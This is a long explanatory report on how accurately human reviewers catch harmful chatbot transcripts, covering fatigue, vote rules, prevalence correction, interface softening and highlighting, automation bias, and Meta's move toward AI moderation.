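| Method | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | About 35–40% | About 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | About 58% | About 3% |
| Majority of nine yes/no answers | 28% | Below 3% |
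| Average of nine recalibrated probabilities | About 55% | Below 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's estimates led to more misses. One likely reason is that when only 20% of cells are cancerous, a well-calibrated person will give many unclear cancerous cells a probability below 50%, which counts as a "no". Epping and colleagues also point out that each person had seen few feedback items, so the individual corrections may have been unstable.

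The average was consistently too low. About three quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Nine people who each lean towards cancer provide stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, but a simple average doesn't reflect this. The second correction raised the probability for many of these cells above 50%, and misses fell to about 9%.

A company could also lower the cutoff for closer reading. If it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should have any transcript with a well-calibrated probability of harm above 10% reread. Yes/no labels don't allow this, because a reviewer who is 40% sure a transcript is harmful and one who is 1% sure would both mark it as safe.

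Two of the study's authors, Epping and Duhaime, list Centaur Labs as an affiliation. Duhaime founded the company, which created DiagnosUs, according to MIT News' *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI*. Centaur Labs says in its documentation that it labels customers' data "primarily through our app, DiagnosUs". The company therefore has a commercial interest in evidence that such a platform can produce good labels for rare targets. The scope for bias is limited because the groups were random and experts had labelled the cells beforehand. Even so, an independent team should repeat the experiment.

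The result may also not apply fully to transcripts. Experts may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, whereas a cell is either cancerous or not. Harm is also likely to be much rarer than 20%, and few companies can afford nine readings of a long conversation. Recalibration would also need regular updates, because if reviewers become more cautious during a shift, a correction based on their morning answers will be too small by the afternoon.

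### Majority votes and single flags

When several people read a transcript, the company has to decide what to do if they disagree. The majority vote fails when each reviewer misses more than half of the harmful transcripts, as described earlier. Another rule is to send a transcript for closer reading if any reviewer flags it. Harm then gets through only if everyone misses it. If three reviewers make independent errors and each misses 60%, the miss rate is

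0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%

A harmless transcript avoids a flag only if all three pass it. If each has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the combined rate is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. In a queue of 10,000 transcripts with 100 harmful ones, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 198 | 17% |
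| Majority of three | 35 | 12 | 75% |
| Any flag from three | 78 | 582 | 12% |

The last rule nearly doubles the number of harmful transcripts found, but someone has to look at about 660 flagged conversations. One reviewer could also find 78 harmful transcripts by flagging more readily, but with the same sensitivity she would make about 1,540 false alarms. So the additional reviewers add information as well as flagging more conversations.

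This gain shrinks if reviewers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where each reviewer misses 20% of the obvious harmful transcripts and all of the subtle ones, three readings lower the miss rate only from 60% to 50.4%, because the reviewers together catch nearly all of the obvious half but still none of the subtle half. Reviewers who all expect harm to be rare, work from the same unclear rule, or read the same transcript at the end of a long shift may share errors this way.

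Breast screening data show how often a single reader can miss a cancer. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's decision, and the clinic recalled the woman for further tests if either asked for it. During the two-year follow-up, 866 women turned out to have cancer. The first reader had missed 250 of them, or 29%.

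A second reader with the same skill and independent errors should have found about 178 of those 250 cancers, but the second readers found 82. Together, the two readers missed 19% of the cancers, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. False alarms also rose less than expected, from 2,312 to 2,842 rather than to about 4,600. Radiologists evidently tend to agree on which images look suspicious, whether or not they are right. Some of the missed cancers were probably not visible to any reader at the time. Radiologists may also read less carefully when they know that a colleague will read the same image.

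According to Becker and colleagues, double reading reduced the prevalence effect in one laboratory experiment but not in another. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an alternative in which different people look for different kinds of target. This led to fewer misses than asking one person to look for everything. One transcript reviewer could look for threats and another for dangerous medical advice, which might also make them less likely to overlook the same things.

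Reading all 10,000 transcripts three times would take 20,000 more readings than a single pass. Rereading only the 1,000 transcripts with high risk scores would add 2,000 readings, but it wouldn't help catch harms that the classifier doesn't recognise. The company should therefore also reread a random sample of the transcripts with low risk scores that reviewers dismissed.

### How fatigue distorts the reported harm rate

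Companies may want to use reviewers' flags to estimate how often their chatbot causes harm. The share of transcripts that reviewers flag is the sum of their hits and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With specificity defined as one minus the false-alarm rate, it is

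true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

If 1% of transcripts are harmful, and reviewers flag 80% of harmful transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, they will flag 2.78% of the queue. The correction gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%.

Now suppose the reviewers tire and their hit rate falls to 60%, but the company doesn't notice and keeps using 80%. They flag 2.58% of the queue, and the correction gives 0.0058 / 0.78, or about 0.74%. The company would report that harm had fallen by about a quarter when only its reviewers' hit rate had changed. It might credit a new version of the chatbot with the improvement.

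If reviewers miss more because they have become more cautious about flagging, false alarms fall too, and the error is much larger. In the earlier example, where hits fell to 60% and false alarms to 0.4%, reviewers flagged about 1% of the queue. The correction then gives a harm rate of about −1.3%. The company would know that a negative rate is wrong, but a smaller change in caution would produce a wrong figure that looked believable.

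The correction is highly sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate because most flags are false alarms when harm is rare. If that rate is off by half a percentage point, the estimate changes by more than 0.6 points, over half of the true value. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 points, the company would need almost 20,000 known harmless transcripts.

With weighted sampling, a single false alarm can also greatly inflate the estimated number of harmful transcripts. In the earlier split of 400 risky and 100 low-risk transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 2% would produce about two false alarms in the low-risk group. Each would count as 90 harmful transcripts, so the two would add 180 to a true total of 100.

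The company can avoid most of this problem by having an expert check every flag before counting it. Reviewers will still miss some harmful transcripts, so if the check removes the false alarms, the true rate is the number of confirmed flags as a share of all transcripts, divided by the hit rate. With 60 confirmed flags in 10,000 transcripts and an assumed hit rate of 80%, the estimate would be 0.6% divided by 0.8, or 0.75%.

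To correct its estimate of harmful transcripts for fatigue, the company needs a separate hit rate (the share of harmful transcripts that reviewers flag) for each part of the shift. Suppose a queue contains 100 harmful transcripts, and reviewers read 50 of them in the morning, when their hit rate is 80%, and 50 in the afternoon, when it is 60%. They would flag 40 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. Dividing each number by its own hit rate gives 50 + 50 = 100, while using 80% for the whole day gives about 88. Known-answer items could supply both hit rates if the harm in them is as hard to spot as in real cases. If reviewers flag 88% of the test items in the morning but only 80% of real harm, the morning estimate will be too low.

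Dobi and colleagues describe this kind of correction as optional. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and to monitor hits and false alarms over time. Leaving the figure uncorrected keeps the correction's uncertainty out of the estimate, but anyone comparing two months would have to check that the labels were equally accurate in both.

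## Interface design and machine assistance

How a conversation is displayed also affects how accurately reviewers flag it. Some designs soften disturbing material to reduce distress, and others direct reviewers' attention, for example by highlighting a suspicious message. To succeed, highlighting must reduce the amount of harm reviewers miss, while softening need only make them feel better without increasing that amount. The two aims can conflict because reviewers often need to see the upsetting words to judge the conversation.

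### Softened hate speech

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 Korean speakers to moderate a fictional news site by keeping or deleting 100 comments, half of them hateful. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different version of the comments. The control group read the original comments, with the target highlighted and the offensive words underlined. A second group saw a grey box over the target. A third read milder wording from an AI model, which, for example, changed Korea's "downfall" to its "embarrassing moment". The fourth saw both changes but could click to see the original words.

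| | Control | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Hateful comments deleted (hits) | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Harmless comments deleted (false alarms) | about 4% | about 4% | about 7% | about 13% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Rise in fatigue score | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

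(The false-alarm rates follow from the groups' overall accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless comments kept when half of the comments are hateful.)

All three groups that read altered text found the hateful comments less severe, and 75% of the people who read softened wording said it had protected their well-being. But mood worsened and fatigue increased in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

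The groups with softened wording deleted slightly more of the hate speech, but this difference was not statistically significant either. If it was real, it probably came from a greater readiness to delete. The fourth group's d′, calculated from the group averages, was lower than the control group's (1.7 against 2.1), and so was its criterion (0.3 against 0.7). One participant who read softened comments said she had often imagined the worst and deleted them. In a queue of 10,000 transcripts with 100 harmful ones, the fourth group's rates would produce 71 hits and almost 1,300 false alarms, compared with 62 and about 400 at the control group's rates.

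Softened wording also made people about 40% slower, a slowdown that would reduce a reviewer's daily output from 29 long transcripts to about 20. Park and colleagues suggest that the longer exposure, and the effort of guessing the original words, may have cancelled out the benefit of milder language. The group with hidden targets finished as fast as the control group and its fatigue rose least, which fits this explanation but could also be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between two groups, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Most people also worked for less than half an hour, so a moderate benefit over a full shift remains possible.

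### Blurred and grey images

Researchers tried obscuring disturbing images before they tried obscuring text. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a moderator needs to see to classify it correctly. They planned to show crowd workers images at different levels of blur and let some of them sharpen an image by clicking, pointing or moving a slider. At that stage they had run only a pilot with harmless images.

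*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments, which had mixed results. In one, working moderators looked at normal images and then altered ones, for two weeks each. The 76 who switched to grey images reported more positive feelings, while the 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer. Neither change affected negative feelings. The moderators had seen the normal images first and may have expected the altered ones to be easier to bear.

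Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 American crowd workers to see one version (normal, grey or blurred) of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. Participants judged whether each image broke Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither grey nor blurred images made a measurable difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories.

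In a second experiment, 365 people chose which version of the images to see, and 70% chose normal images, about half of them because they wanted to be accurate. Those who chose altered images fared no better on any measure. They also found their unwanted memories slightly more distressing, possibly because more sensitive people chose altered images. Yet about two thirds of those who chose grey images, and half of those who chose blurred ones, said the images had affected them less. A company that only asked its reviewers whether such a tool helped would probably get a misleading answer.

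Accuracy barely differed between versions. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, every group averaged between 13.4 and 13.7 correct answers. But these were easy cases, and Lewitzka and colleagues had excluded anyone who got more than three wrong, so the comparison was very unlikely to reveal a serious loss of accuracy. It also doesn't show how blurring affects accuracy on ambiguous images.

People might benefit more if they could adjust the blur on each image separately. In an earlier experiment by Das and colleagues, people who could set the blur with a slider reported a better mood afterwards than people who saw the images unblurred. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (Mihalache and Szostak, 2025), a chapter on moderators' tools, recommends making such features optional, because moderators will avoid or resent a tool that slows them down or makes them less accurate.

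### What softer wording could hide in a transcript

Rewording a comment can remove the evidence that it is abusive, whereas turning an image grey leaves its content visible. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, softening sometimes replaced an ethnic slur with the neutral name of the group. When participants saw the original comments in interviews, some wanted to delete comments they had kept. Those who could click to see the original words were able to catch the slurs.

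These comments were short, and the researchers had picked the best three of ten paraphrases of each one by hand. A company could not do that for every message in a long conversation. Paraphrasing software might reword a girl's question about getting rid of a meal before her parents notice as one about "feeling better after dinner". The chatbot's practical tips would then look like ordinary advice, even if the software left them unchanged.

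If the software also softens the chatbot's reply, it may remove the encouragement that made the reply harmful. It could also make a conversation that grows steadily more violent seem equally mild throughout. Hiding names is another problem, because reviewers need to know whether a threat is aimed at a real classmate or a fictional character.

A company could limit these risks by softening only graphic descriptions and leaving names, numbers, instructions and the chatbot's replies unchanged. It could also require reviewers to see the original before they dismiss a transcript, since some may not look if given the choice. One participant in the *HateBuffer* experiment found it less stressful not to look and opened the original wording only twice. Others liked being able to prepare themselves before seeing the original, which they could still do if it appeared only after a click.

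### Highlighting suspicious messages

Highlighting is most obviously useful in long transcripts. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in message 58 of 60, a highlight can direct the reviewer to it before she tires or gives up.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which Google tested highlights during reviewers' regular work. A language model picked out keywords that explained its verdict on a text, and reviewers who had opted in saw these words highlighted. In two weeks with highlights, their hit rate was nine percentage points higher than in the two weeks before, and the share of their flags that were correct was 11 points higher. Reviews took about as long as before.

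If the reviewers had only become readier to flag, a smaller share of their flags would usually have been correct, so they may have become better at recognising harm. However, they read different items in the two periods, more than 500 in each, and there was no comparison group. Easier cases, a larger share of harmful items or two more weeks of practice could also have improved the results. The volunteers may have been unusually willing to use the tool.

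Highlights help only if the reviewer agrees that the marked words are harmful. The *HateBuffer* control group saw the offensive words underlined and still kept 38% of the hateful comments. *HateBuffer* also underlined keywords in the harmless comments, so the underlining didn't reveal which comments were hateful. These participants probably saw the words but disagreed with the official label, and a brighter highlight would not change their minds.

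A higher overall hit rate can also hide an increase in misses on transcripts the software doesn't mark. Suppose reviewers flag 80 of 100 harmful transcripts without help. Software then highlights the harm in 80 of the 100, and reviewers flag 95% of those, or 76. If their hit rate on the other 20 falls from 80% to 40%, they flag eight of those. The company sees the total rise to 84, but reviewers now miss 12 of the 20 unmarked transcripts, up from four. Their hit rate on unmarked transcripts could fall as low as 20% before the total dropped back to 80.

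This case is hypothetical, but the letter-search experiments described in the previous section suggest that pointing out one kind of target does not help people find another. A company can detect such a problem by including known-answer items in which the software has failed to mark the harm, and reporting the hit rate for those items separately.

Thomas and colleagues warn that a language model may overlook a short harmful passage that someone has deliberately surrounded with harmless text. Long chatbot conversations may often have the same pattern unintentionally. When harm develops gradually, there may be no single message worth highlighting, so the software would have to mark several related messages and show them together.

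### Summaries and pre-filled labels

A 300-word summary takes just over a minute to read, even if the transcript would take an hour. A summary could remind a reviewer of the beginning of the transcript when she reaches the end, or help her continue after a break. It could also warn her of what is coming. Park and colleagues cite research in which people felt less affected by criticism of their posts when they first read a summary of the criticism.

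But a reviewer who reads only the summary can judge only what the software included in it. If the summary describes the dieting conversation as "questions about nutrition and family meals", she has no reason to flag the conversation. This risk is greater if the company uses the same AI model for the summary and the chatbot, since a model that wrote a harmful reply may also fail to classify it as harmful. Links from each statement in the summary to the original messages would make checking easier, though a strict quota would discourage reviewers from using them.

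More modestly, Mihalache and Szostak recommend showing the relevant part of a rule beside the content. Moderators often have to switch between windows to look up policies or a user's history. A reviewer who could see the rule and the earlier messages together would have less to remember, which may help her stay accurate for longer.

A pre-filled label requires the least effort from a reviewer. The form opens with "harmless" already selected, and she confirms or changes it. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a reviewer who confirms every label without reading will be right about 99% of the time. The design therefore encourages the quick, habitual answers that can cause misses when harm is rare. It also makes it hard to tell later whether she agreed with the label or just clicked.

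### When reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong label or assume that a transcript without a warning is safe. It also makes reviewers agree with each other more often, which a company could mistake for better work.

Suppose each reviewer labels 80% of a set of difficult transcripts correctly and makes errors independently of the others. Two reviewers then agree on 68% of the transcripts (0.8² + 0.2²). If they also see labels from a machine that is right 80% of the time, and each accepts its label on a random 80% of transcripts and judges the rest alone, each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 88% of the transcripts. The accuracy of a majority vote of three reviewers falls from about 90% to 81%, because the reviewers now share the machine's mistakes.

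Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) found in *SODA-EVAL* that agreement rose when raters saw GPT-4's comments in a task close to transcript review. Five people rated 100 replies from AI-generated dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw a list of problems that GPT-4 had found in each reply, such as contradictions, but not GPT-4's rating, and could revise their own. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation between the group's ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82.

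The experiment can't show whether the raters deferred to GPT-4 or noticed real problems they had overlooked, because nobody had independently established the correct ratings. In a separate check of 200 replies, people considered GPT-4's detection of problems correct 86% of the time on average, so most of its hints were probably useful but a substantial minority were not. Raters changed a rating only when GPT-4 had listed a problem, and they usually lowered it. The hints therefore did not help with problems that both the rater and GPT-4 had missed.

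People gave their own rating before seeing the hints, so it was possible to measure how far the hints moved them. A company could use items with known answers to tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose a reviewer first flags 80 of 100 harmful transcripts. After seeing the machine's opinion, she flags 12 more but withdraws four correct flags, which leaves 88 correct flags. If she had seen the machine's opinion first, the company would see only the 88 and would not know that the opinion had led her to miss four transcripts she would have flagged on her own.

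Showing the hint after the reviewer's first answer also saves her no reading time, because she has to read the transcript without help. She may defend that answer, or give it carelessly because she knows a hint is coming. Mendonça and colleagues did not test a group that saw the hints first, and the Google reviewers saw highlights from the start, so neither experiment shows which order leads to fewer misses. Only a randomised comparison of the two orders would settle that question.

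Another design, which Thomas and colleagues call human rater validation, never shows the reviewer the machine's label. If the machine confidently disagrees with her, another person reads the item. In a test on comments, the model disagreed with the original human label in 5,896 of 80,000 judgements, or 7.4%. The researchers reread 400 of these cases. For hate speech they sided with the model in 49% and with the human label in 43%, while for violent extremism they sided with the model in 34% and the human label in 50%. (In the rest, they lacked the context to decide.)

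The researchers were not trained in the policies, so these percentages are rough. But they suggest that neither the reviewer nor the machine should be trusted automatically when the two disagree, which is a good argument against pre-filled labels. At the same rate of disagreement, a queue of 10,000 transcripts would need about 740 second readings, compared with 20,000 extra readings if three people read everything. Some harms would still be missed, because nobody rereads a transcript that both the reviewer and the machine consider safe.

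### What remains when software removes the easy cases

Software can also shorten the queue by removing clearly harmless transcripts. Thomas and colleagues tested this on user reports at Google, about 90% of which were wrong. On a sample of 2,700 items, they estimated that a model could remove 41.5% of the queue and still send reviewers 95.1% of the content that broke the rules.

In a queue of 1,000 reports with 100 real violations, the filter would pass 585 reports to reviewers, including about 95 of the violations. The prevalence would rise from 10% to 16%, and with the same staff, reviewers would have 71% more time for each report. But they would never see about five violations. If they caught 80% of the violations they saw, they would find 76 instead of 80. To find 80, they would have to catch about 84%. Extra time and a higher prevalence might raise their hit rate that much, but the pilot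 could not test this because Google ran the model in the background while people still read every report.

Removing clearly harmful content from the review queue lowers the prevalence of harm in what remains. In a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, the model could send 61% of the hate speech straight to enforcement, and about 95% of the comments it sent there were hateful. In a queue of 1,000 comments with 100 hateful ones, the same settings would send about 61 hateful comments and 28 harmless ones to enforcement, so only 69% of those sent would be hateful. Reviewers would be spared the worst material, but only about 4% of the remaining comments would be hateful, and most of those would be subtle. Reviewers are likely to miss the most when harm is both rare and subtle.

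Mihalache and Szostak write that automation increasingly handles the straightforward cases and leaves moderators with a "gray area", where they have to interpret detailed rules and cultural context. Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones took more time and thought. A review queue can therefore become more tiring even when its content is less disturbing.

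A company that uses software to filter out easy transcripts has to lower its reviewers' quotas, or they will have too little time for the difficult ones. Suppose a reviewer has a quota of 30 transcripts and seven hours to read them. Twenty are easy and take ten minutes each, and ten are difficult and take 22 minutes each. If the software removes the easy ones and the company fills her day with difficult ones, she can read 19. If her quota stays at 30, she has only 14 minutes for each transcript instead of the 22 she needs.

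Researchers disagree about why attention declines, so it is unclear whether removing the easy cases from a reviewer's queue would tire her faster or keep her more alert. The hit rate is likely to be lower on the new queue even if reviewers are just as alert, because the easy cases no longer raise it.

### Meta's move to automated moderation

Meta is attempting this change on a very large scale with social media posts. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside firms' moderators and more on AI systems built on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It had already handed about half of human moderation requests to such models in 2025 and plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial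 Times. Under the plan, people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

According to a company statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the AI systems in the latest tests made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing the rules, and found 10% more violations. Both figures are relative to human performance. If people had wrongly removed ten posts, the AI would have wrongly removed about nine. If people had found 60 of 100 violations, the AI would have found 66.

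Harrison Dupré relays a much less favourable account that Meta employees gave The Guardian. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should have left alone. They described the remaining staff as "skeleton teams" and said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another account of the Guardian report, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase may reflect more mistakes, more reporting to the group, or both. The employees' accounts are good evidence of understaffing but cannot establish an error rate.

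Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose 80% of the test posts were in English, people made mistakes equally often in every language, and the AI made 25% fewer mistakes than people in English but 35% more in other languages. The AI would then make 13% fewer mistakes overall (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.87). Only results for each language and type of harm would show whether something like this happened.

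Meta gave no such breakdown in that statement. Its own account of the change, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), reports results for a few policy areas. The AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But neither source gives the number of items tested, the error rates behind the percentages, or the share of harmful content that people and AI each missed.

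Meta did not describe the working conditions of the human reviewers it compared with its AI. If they were ordinary moderators working to a quota, some of the AI's advantage may come from their fatigue or lack of time, and a slower pace might have closed the gap. The result also depends on who decided which answers were mistakes. Meta writes that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using a system. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the same reviewers made those decisions and supplied the correct answers for the test, the AI could score well partly by repeating their mistakes.

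Meta regularly publishes some measurements, including estimates of the prevalence of several kinds of harmful content and, since its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, worldwide figures on wrongful removals. Wrongful removals are false alarms, so those figures don't measure misses. The prevalence estimates depend on the people who label the samples. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because it had changed reviewers' training and the way they worked.

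Meta plans to use AI to help measure the prevalence of harmful posts as well. This could make the labels more consistent and spare people a lot of repetitive reading. But if the AI that measures harm misses the same posts as the AI that removes it, those posts will stay online and be missing from the estimate. To find them, Meta would still need people to label a random sample without seeing the AI's answer.
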